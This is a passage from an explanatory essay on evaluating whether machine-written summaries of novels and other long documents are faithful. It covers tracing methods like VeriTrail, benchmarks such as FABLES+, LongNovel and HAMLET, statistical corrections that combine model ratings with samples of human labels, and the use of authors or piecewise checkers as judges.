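VeriTrail can also suggest where an error came from. If the chunk summary supports a claim but the chunk does not, the model probably introduced the error when it summarized the chunk.

VeriTrail would trace the marriage proposal that a model wrongly found in *Pride and Prejudice* down through the summaries to the passage in which someone asks for the heroine's hand. If the rater correctly reads this as an invitation to dance, it rejects the claim and traces the error to the chunk summary. But the rater could make the same mistake as the first model, which misread the passage because it did not have the rest of the chapter. If the rest is in the next chunk, VeriTrail may never check it, since it follows only the texts that supplied evidence.

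### VeriTrail's results

To test this, Metropolitansky and Larson needed summaries with all their intermediate steps, which Kim and colleagues had not kept. They took 22 of the 26 *FABLES* books, reused the original chunk summaries and had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 write the later summaries again. They call the resulting 734 labeled claims FABLES+.

They compared VeriTrail with several other methods. One searched by meaning for the 15 chunks closest to the claim and had GPT-4o judge the claim from them. Two gave the whole book to a model with a long context window, Gemini 1.5 Pro or GPT-4.1 Mini. Three used small models trained to tell whether one text follows from another, and the table shows the best of these, Bespoke-MiniCheck. VeriTrail ran on GPT-4o and stopped after one or three failed rounds.

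| Method | Errors caught (%) | Flagged claims that were errors (%) | True claims accepted (%) | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops after three failures | 70.8 | 75.6 | 96.4 | $1.20 |
| VeriTrail, stops after one failure | 86.5 | 44.1 | 82.8 | $0.90 |
| Search by meaning, GPT-4o | 69.8 | 39.6 | 83.3 | $0.12 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 60.4 | 29.9 | 77.7 | not given |
| Whole book, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.2 | 33.7 | 90.3 | $0.38 |
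| Whole book, GPT-4.1 Mini | 17.7 | 68.0 | 98.7 | $0.06 |

With three failures allowed, VeriTrail's F1 score on errors works out to 0.73. This is higher than Claude's 0.582 in the earlier test, but the tests used different claims, and errors were more common in FABLES+. Flagging every claim would score about 0.24 on FABLES+, compared with 0.17 in the earlier test.

The most precise version cost $1.20 per claim, about three quarters as much as a reader's label. With a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one allowed failure, VeriTrail cost $0.09 per claim and still did better than the other methods.

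The whole-book raters did badly here, although giving the model the whole book had worked best for Kim and colleagues. This does not show that tracing is better than reading the whole book. GPT-4o was not a whole-book rater, and its context window was too small for the longest novels. GPT-4.1 Mini is a small, cheap model, so its 17.7% is weak evidence of what a large model could do.

Metropolitansky and Larson also tested, on six of the books, which part of VeriTrail gave it its advantage. They kept the tracing but replaced the sentence selection with the search by meaning. On books, this version did worse than the search by meaning alone with 15 or 25 chunks, and about as well with five. VeriTrail's advantage on novels therefore came mainly from having a language model pick out the relevant sentences. Tracing did help on their other collection, answers to questions about a large set of news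 articles.

VeriTrail was also tested on six books with the true-or-false prompt from *FABLES*. It caught 56% of the errors with that prompt and 81% with its own, which makes the model list the evidence and reason through it before answering. With its own prompt, it also accepted more of the true claims, 84.5% instead of 76.7%. GPT-4.1 Mini, however, did slightly better with the *FABLES* prompt. The model raters may therefore have missed some errors in 2024 because of the prompt.

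The model made some mistakes even when it had the right evidence. For example, it accepted the false claim that Charlie Brown, the heroine of Zoë Folbigg's *Fairytale of New York*, is eager to reunite with her husband Harry. Charlie was looking forward to the reunion, and the model took this to imply that they were married.

### Who labelled FABLES+

Metropolitansky and Larson reused the readers' work wherever they could. GPT-4o checked whether each new claim followed from a claim that a reader had labelled faithful, or from a reader's quotations or comments, and the researchers reviewed every match. For example, the new claim "Altha is accused of the murder of John Milburn" counted as supported because a reader had accepted a claim that the villagers in *Weyward* believe Altha used her powers to make John Milburn's cows trample him to death.

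Matching settled 48% of the claims, all as supported. The researchers labelled the other 52%, about 380 claims, themselves. When they describe the data, they do not mention hiring labellers who had read the novels, but they explain in detail how they recruited, tested and paid four annotators for the news articles.

All of the claims labelled unsupported, 14% of the total, are therefore in the part that the researchers labelled. They may have read the books, but if they relied on searching the text, they probably found wrong names and places more easily than wrong motives. VeriTrail also picks out relevant sentences, so it may do best on the same errors that a person searching the text would find.

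The reused claims may also be easier than average. Each one matched something a reader had already accepted or written about the same book, and a fact that appears in two summaries is usually prominent.

### LongNovel and the effect of length

Neither of these tests shows how a rater's performance changes with text length. *LongNovel*, from August 2026, tests this at four lengths, using 29 Chinese novels and English book chapters from BookSum. It joins neighbouring chapters until they reach the target length.

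Token counts depend on the model's tokenizer, especially for Chinese. The table gives the average length in tokens for Qwen3, which the study used to build the texts, and for GPT-4o.

| Target length | Average tokens, Qwen3 | Average tokens, GPT-4o | Summaries in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 15,810 | 21,630 | 200 |
| 32,000 | 32,090 | 43,810 | 200 |
| 64,000 | 63,760 | 87,320 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 100,210 | 139,680 | 100 |

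At every length, half of the summaries contain errors, and the rater scores the whole summary for consistency instead of judging one claim. A score of 2 or less out of 5 counts as finding an error.

Some of the errors are natural mistakes in summaries that GPT-4o and two Chinese models wrote. Two other models scored these summaries, and a third made the final decision. Models planted the rest by rewriting accurate summaries to include up to three of eight kinds of error, such as a wrong name, number, time, cause or relationship, or an event that never happens.

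Planted errors let researchers test each kind of error equally, but they may be easier to find than natural ones. Changing a name in an accurate summary leaves the rest of the sentence intact, so a search for the event will usually reveal the change. In *FABLES*, by contrast, many errors involved motives and relationships that a model had built up over several rounds of merging.

Two human annotators reviewed 204 of the 600 test summaries, comparing each summary that contained errors with one that did not. Their agreement on whether a summary had errors was 0.902. This task is much easier than a reader's job in *FABLES*, because comparing the two versions shows where to look. The data also include well-known English books and Chinese novels from the internet, so a strong model may have seen many of them in training.

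The raters in *LongNovel* include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, all much newer than the raters of 2024. The study concludes that the test is still challenging for current models, which is some evidence that judging whole summaries remains difficult. The scores cannot be compared with those from FABLES or FABLES+, however, because a rater has to notice one wrong detail in a summary of up to 1,500 words, which is harder in one respect than checking a single claim.

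### Judging against one chunk

Deng and colleagues avoid the length problem by never showing the judge the whole book. Their framework, HAMLET, cuts each of 16 recent novels into chunks of 4,000 tokens. For each chunk, GPT-4o lists the key facts at three levels, from the main theme down to small details, and writes questions that those facts answer. The model under test reads the whole novel and answers each question with a short summary. GPT-4o then compares the summary with the chunk and its key facts to measure how many of the facts it includes and whether it is accurate.

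To validate the method, three graduate students who worked on language technology judged samples of its output and resolved their disagreements by discussion. They checked 1,185 key facts and agreed with GPT-4o's filter on 96.2% of the facts it had kept and 96.4% of those it had removed. Deng and colleagues also report that the automatic evaluation agreed with the experts more than 90% of the time, did better than crowd workers, and cost up to 25 times less than FineSurE, another automatic method.

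The filter's figures are convincing because they cover the rejected facts separately. An overall agreement of 90% is harder to interpret without knowing how many statements were false. On the 723 claims from *FABLES*, a rater that accepted everything would agree with the readers 90.5% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus agreed 91.8% of the time.

The experts also checked a different kind of statement. Each question in HAMLET concerns one chunk, so a judge can settle most answers from a few pages. This suits questions about details, but it would not work for the true claim that Emily in *How to Solve Your Own Murder* was pregnant with John's child, which a judge who saw only one of the 1966 chapters would have to call unsupported.

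HAMLET can therefore reasonably replace readers in testing whether a model can find and report what happens in a given part of a novel. It does not replace them in checking a summary of the whole book, because nobody knows in advance which chunk each claim depends on.

### What has changed since 2024

The scores in *FABLES* probably no longer show how well a model can rate summaries. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo are several generations old, and newer models had already scored higher on NoCha by early 2025. The *FABLES* prompt also asked for an answer without reasoning, and VeriTrail caught far more errors with a more careful prompt. With that prompt, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached an F1 score of 0.73. A current model with the whole book and room to reason would very probably beat the 0.582 reported in *FABLES*.

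Whether such a model could replace readers is much less clear. Readers find errors in whole-book summaries, and none of the three later tests measures how many of those errors a model would also find. Researchers labelled the errors in FABLES+, models inserted many of those in *LongNovel*, and HAMLET checks each answer against a single chunk.

Better summaries also make the rater's job harder. In FABLES+, about one claim in seven was false. If VeriTrail checked 1,000 claims with that error rate in its most precise setting, it would catch about 100 of the 140 errors and wrongly reject about 30 true claims. If a better model wrote the summaries, perhaps only 20 of the 1,000 claims would be false, close to the rate for Claude 3 Opus in *FABLES*. With the same accuracy, VeriTrail would then catch 14 errors and reject 35 true claims, so most of its flags would be wrong. A rater therefore has to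 reject fewer true claims as summaries improve to remain equally useful.

Repeating the 2024 experiment with Claude Opus 5 and prompt caching would now cost less than $60. But the result would be hard to interpret because the readers' labels have been online since 2024 and the model may have trained on them. The experiment would also count the readers' mistakes as correct answers. If a stronger model correctly rejected a claim that the reader had accepted, it would lose points, and only someone else who knew the novel could tell that the model was right.

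## Evaluating many long documents with few readers

At $40 per summary, few research groups can afford to have readers judge summaries of hundreds of books. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers, published between 2018 and 2022, that tested systems on summaries of 150 words or more. In 119 of them (73%), no human evaluated the long summaries. Twenty papers called human evaluation of such summaries slow, difficult or expensive, mainly because the texts are long.

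A study can use fewer readers by having them label only some of the claims, by reusing their labels, or by having them correct a model that rates everything.

### Labelling a sample of the claims

Krishna and colleagues tested the first option on clause judgments they had already collected for 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. They scored each summary using only a random share of its clauses, from 10% to 90%, and compared this with its score from all its clauses. They repeated this with 1,000 random subsets.

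When partial scores were computed from half the clauses, their Kendall's tau with the full scores was between 0.78 and 0.89. Kendall's tau measures how often two sets of scores put a pair of summaries in the same order. It is 1 if they always do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A tau of 0.78 means that the partial and full scores order 89% of pairs the same way. Some of this agreement arises because the sampled clauses also count towards the full score.

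Sampling half the clauses also raised the standard deviation between annotators by 30% to 40%. For the stories, sampled clauses gave more consistent scores than one rating for the whole summary, however small the sample. For the biomedical articles, the whole-summary rating was more consistent when the sample was 30% of the clauses or less.

The sample has to be random, because a list of claims usually follows the order of the summary, and a reader who labels the first 12 of 24 would never check the end of the book. Krishna and colleagues also got more accurate scores when each annotator had a different sample. If three annotators each label their own random half, about 88% of the clauses get at least one label, compared with 50% if they all label the same half. But only about 13% of the clauses get all three labels, instead of 50%, which makes agreement harder to measure.

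Checking half as many claims saves less than half the time, because annotators first have to get to know the text. In the experiment with planted errors, the median time per clause was 116 seconds for the first five clauses and 41 seconds overall. People who have already read the novel should need less time at the start.

Sampling also suits *FABLES* because claims about the same book are correlated. With the weak correlation assumed earlier (ρ = 0.05), labelling half the claims about the 26 books would widen the margin of error on the overall score from 3.9 to only 4.2 points. Labelling half the claims about 52 books, for about the same fee, would reduce the margin to about 3 points.

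Labeling only a sample of the claims works badly when errors are rare. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged this but thought it didn't matter in 2023, when summaries had plenty of errors. Readers found only 12 errors in the 24 usable summaries by Claude 3 Opus. A random half of the claims in those summaries would contain about six errors but could easily contain three or nine, so the estimated error rate could easily be as low as 1.1% or as high as 3.3%. Readers also need to see the complete list of claims before they comment on omissions, even if they label only half of it.

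### Reusing labels for claims with the same meaning

Summaries of the same book repeat some of the same claims, and in the consistency check by Kim and colleagues, readers gave the repeated claims the same label every time. If 36% of the claims in each summary after the first were repeats, as in that check, a reader could label about 86 claims per book instead of 121, and a model could copy those labels to the repeated claims.

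For FABLES+, Metropolitansky and Larson copied a label to a new claim only when something a reader had accepted or written implied that claim. This rule is sound for true claims. If Alex attends a gathering at Helen's house in *The Guest*, it is also true that she attends a gathering.

The rule fails for false claims. It is false that Alex attends a gathering at Victor's house, but she may still attend one elsewhere. A "false" label carries over only to claims that imply the one the reader rejected, such as a new claim that Alex arrives late at Victor's gathering.

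Most of the judgments saved are therefore of true claims. Models seldom invent the same false event, so readers still have to judge nearly all the errors.

When a study reuses labels, a wrong label can spread to every claim that matches it. A model may also treat two claims as equivalent when they aren't, such as the claims that Roman "is engaged" and "was engaged" to Elinor in *Divine Rivals*. Metropolitansky and Larson also assumed that the readers' comments and quotations were true, but a reader can misremember and a quoted character can be lying. A study that reuses labels should have readers relabel a random sample of the matched claims without seeing the copied labels, and report how often the two labels differ.

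### Letting a model rate everything and readers correct it

A model can label every claim cheaply, but its average may be too high or too low. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to correct such an average with a small random sample of human labels. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name *difference estimator*:

estimate = M + (R − m)

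M is the share of claims the model accepts in the large set, which readers do not label. R is the share readers accept in the sample, and m is the share the model accepts in that sample. The part in brackets is the model's average error with the sign reversed.

Suppose that a study has 10,500 claims. The numbers in this example are invented. Readers label a random sample of 500, and the model labels all 10,500. In the sample, the labels look like this:

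| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 445 | 25 |
| Model rejects | 5 | 25 |

1. Readers accept 450 of the 500 claims, so R is 90%.
2. The model accepts 470 of the same claims, so m is 94%. It is too lenient by 4 points.
3. The model accepts 9,300 of the other 10,000 claims, so M is 93%.
4. The estimate is 93 + (90 − 94) = 89%.

The estimate is a point lower than the readers' own average because the model accepted fewer claims in the large set than in the sample, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier. If the claims are independent, the margin of error is

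1.96 × √(σ²_d / n + σ²_m / N)

where n is the number of claims in the sample, N is the number in the large set, σ²_d is the variance of the difference between the model's label and the reader's, and σ²_m is the variance of the model's labels. Here the margin is 2.2 points. With the readers' labels alone it would be 2.6 points, and readers would have to label about 730 claims to bring it down to 2.2.

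The model's ratings therefore replace about 230 human labels, which would cost $380 at the rate in *FABLES*. But having Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 rate 10,500 claims would cost between $420 and $840 at the prices estimated earlier. For novels, this method makes sense mainly when readers are hard to find. It saves more when the judges are expensive. If a lawyer charged $200 an hour and took five and a half minutes per claim, 230 labels would cost about $4,200.

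### Why readers should not check only the flagged claims

If readers see only the claims that the model rejects, they will miss any errors among the claims it accepts. In the invented example, the model rejects 700 of the 10,000 claims. If its rejections are right as often as in the sample, readers would confirm about 580 of them as errors and restore the other 120. The study would then report about 94% of the claims as faithful, including every claim that the model accepted.

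This is further from 89% than the model's own 93%, even though readers labelled 200 more claims than in the random sample. Readers corrected the model only where it was too strict. They never saw the roughly 500 errors among the 9,300 claims it accepted, and nothing in the results would show that those errors exist.

Flagged claims are still useful for collecting examples of errors. In the example, 700 flagged claims contain about 580 errors, while 500 random claims contain 50. Researchers who want both error examples and an estimate of the overall error rate could draw random samples from the flagged and accepted claims separately, then weight the results by the size of each group. Most published versions of the correction assume that earlier answers don't influence which claims readers see next, but researchers have extended it to cases where they do, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM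 Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

### How good the model has to be

When about 90% of claims are faithful, the correction narrows the margin of error only if the model disagrees with readers on fewer than about 9% of claims. Above that, the margin is wider than with the readers' labels alone. In the 2024 test on 723 claims from *FABLES*, Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the readers on 8.2%, so the correction would have helped very little. GPT-4 Turbo disagreed on 12.3%, which would have made the margin about a fifth wider.

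*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) avoids this problem by multiplying the model's labels by a number λ (lambda) wherever they appear in the formula. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the readers' labels, and if λ is 1, it is the formula above. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is correct on average, even if the model is biased. With the best λ and a very large unlabelled set, the variance falls by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the model's labels and the readers'.

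For Claude 3 Opus, r was 0.54 on the 723 claims, so 100 reader labels would have been worth about 140. For GPT-4 Turbo, r was 0.32, so 100 labels would have been worth about 111. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) found similarly small gains for short news summaries, where 100 human judgments were worth between 103 and 116. With VeriTrail's published accuracy on FABLES+, 100 reader labels would be worth about 190.

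Adding labels from a weak model doesn't help much. *The RAT* (2026) started with 200 human-labelled samples from a question-answering test and added automatic labels from GPT-4o mini. But the model often accepted wrong answers, so the extra labels barely reduced the uncertainty.

The method also relies on assumptions that are hard to meet with novels:

- The labelled claims have to be a random sample of all the claims. Readers can label only books they have read, so if most of them read romances and the model is better at rating romances, the correction will be too small for everything else.
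- The model must not have learned from the labels. A model that trained on the published *FABLES* annotations would look more accurate on those claims than on new ones, and the correction would again be too small.
- The readers have to be right. The correction moves the model's average towards the readers' average, including any errors that the readers missed.

*STORYSUMM* shows how incomplete human labels can mislead. Subbiah and colleagues tested the automatic rater from *FABLES* on their short stories. When they scored it against one group of annotators' labels, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries) was within two points of the human experts'. They warn that someone with only those labels might conclude that the rater was as good as an expert.

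### Authors as judges of their own work

Few people read contracts, case files or internal reports for pleasure, so a study can't recruit people who happen to have read them. But whoever wrote each document may still know it well.

Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with fiction in *Reading Subtext*. They recruited nine writers, eight with a writing degree and seven with published work, who provided 25 short stories that had never appeared online. The stories averaged 4,327 tokens, and none was longer than 9,900. The researchers asked GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B to summarize each story in about 400 words. The summaries averaged about 500 words for GPT-4 and Llama and 373 for Claude, which declined to summarize two of the stories.

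The writers rated the summaries of their own stories from 1 to 4 on four questions: whether the summary covered the important plot points, was accurate, read well, and analyzed the themes correctly. Seven of them also highlighted individual errors. The researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes to read one story and review its summaries, while the writers needed about 5 to 10 minutes for the ratings.

The savings in money were much smaller. The writers received $50 per story for the ratings and another $1,150 in total for highlighting errors. The total was $2,400 for the 25 stories, or about $32 per summary, which is not much less than readers in *FABLES* received for judging a summary of a whole novel.

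The writers gave full marks for accuracy to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. Newer models have replaced all three, but the kinds of error are still informative. The writers highlighted 104 factual errors and 104 cases of unsupported analysis. The most common factual errors concerned what characters did (39) and felt (23). In one story, the narrator reaches a summit and says "The cold settled into me," by which the writer meant that he died. In one summary, he decides to stay there instead.

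An outside reader might have accepted that summary. Authors know what their hints mean, but they may also mark a summary down for missing something that isn't clear on the page. This matters a great deal for a contract, because a court may care more about the wording than about what the drafter had in mind. A second judge who has worked with the contract but did not write it would help to separate what it says from what the drafter meant.

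The models were poor substitutes for the writers. The automatic rater from *FABLES* gave all three systems an average of 0.99, although the writers found large differences between them. Its correlation with the writers' accuracy ratings was 0.29, and GPT-4's was 0.37. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.37 would make 100 of the writers' ratings as informative as about 116.

Confidential documents also need protection. Subbiah and colleagues told the writers that AI companies might keep their stories for 30 to 90 days, and asked those companies not to train on them. An organisation that uses a commercial model to summarize case files would first have to settle how long the company may keep the files and whether it may train on them.

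### Paying people to read, or splitting the work

When no author is available, researchers have to pay someone to read the book. Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 books. On average, each person took more than 12 hours to read a book and over an hour more to write a summary. At $18 an hour, the average pay for readers in *FABLES*, the 80 readings and summaries would cost at least $18,700. The readers gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and over 15% a score of 5, but on average they rated people's summaries much higher than the model's.

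For training, Wu and colleagues had workers check each summary only against the text it summarized. Their program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. Reading a passage and comparing two summaries of it took about four minutes.

At that rate, checking all 200 passages would take about 13 hours, the same time as reading the book. Splitting the work saves time only if workers check just a sample of the passages. It also lets many people share the work on one book.

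| | Authors | Paid readers | Workers checking pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Subbiah and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
| Source | Their own short story | A whole book | A passage, or summaries of passages |
| Time | 5 to 10 minutes per story, for three summaries | Over 12 hours to read | About 4 minutes per passage |
| Main weakness | May judge by what they meant to write | Cost | Don't know the rest of the book |

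Workers who check pieces can catch some errors very well. One model added characters from the *Hunger Games* trilogy to its summary of the prequel, in which they do not appear. Anyone comparing the summary of a passage with the passage itself would notice this. But several kinds of whole-book error can pass every check:

- **Meaning that depends on the rest of the book.** The mistaken marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* would look right to a worker who had only that passage.
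- **Identity.** In *Divine Rivals*, one accurate summary can mention Carver and another Roman, and neither worker would know that they are the same man. The people who read whole books for Wu and colleagues reported confusion between characters as the most frequent and serious problem. In *Reading Subtext*, 15 of the 18 errors about characters came from Llama, the only model that summarized longer stories in pieces, although it was also the weakest of the three.
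- **Time.** A passage may not make clear that it is a flashback. Readers found that the model handled scene changes and flashbacks badly, for example in Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom*, which is not told in order.
- **Importance.** A worker has no way to notice that a summary leaves out a clue that matters only at the end of the book.

Wu and colleagues considered letting workers consult the original text when a summary was confusing or contradictory. They decided against it because their model could take in only a little text and the task would become harder for the workers. Access to the original would probably not have helped with the marriage proposal, since nothing about that summary looks confusing.

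Nonfiction may be easier to summarize. Six of the 40 books were nonfiction, and all six were among the 11 with the highest-rated machine-written summaries. But they were popular books such as Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*, and in a contract, as in a novel, a later passage can change the meaning of an earlier one. Suppose clause 4 gives a supplier 30 days to deliver, and clause 38 suspends that deadline during a strike. A worker who sees only clause 4 would accept a summary that states the deadline without the exception. Similarly, a witness may make a statement on page 20 of a case file and withdraw it on page 300.

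Unlike novels, contracts often state which clauses depend on each other, so a checker could receive each clause together with its definitions and every clause that refers to it. Somebody has to read a case file in full, because case files seldom have such references and, with many contributors, may have no author who knows the whole file.

Asking authors to judge summaries works best for internal reports. An organisation with 2,000 machine-written summaries could have a model rate all of them, ask the authors of 200 randomly chosen reports to rate the summaries of their own work, and use their ratings to correct the model's average. If many authors have left or don't reply, the sample is no longer random. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of human ratings such a design needs for a given precision. It accepts replacing human raters entirely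 only in low-stakes settings where it is clear what the raters are measuring. Case files would rarely meet that condition.
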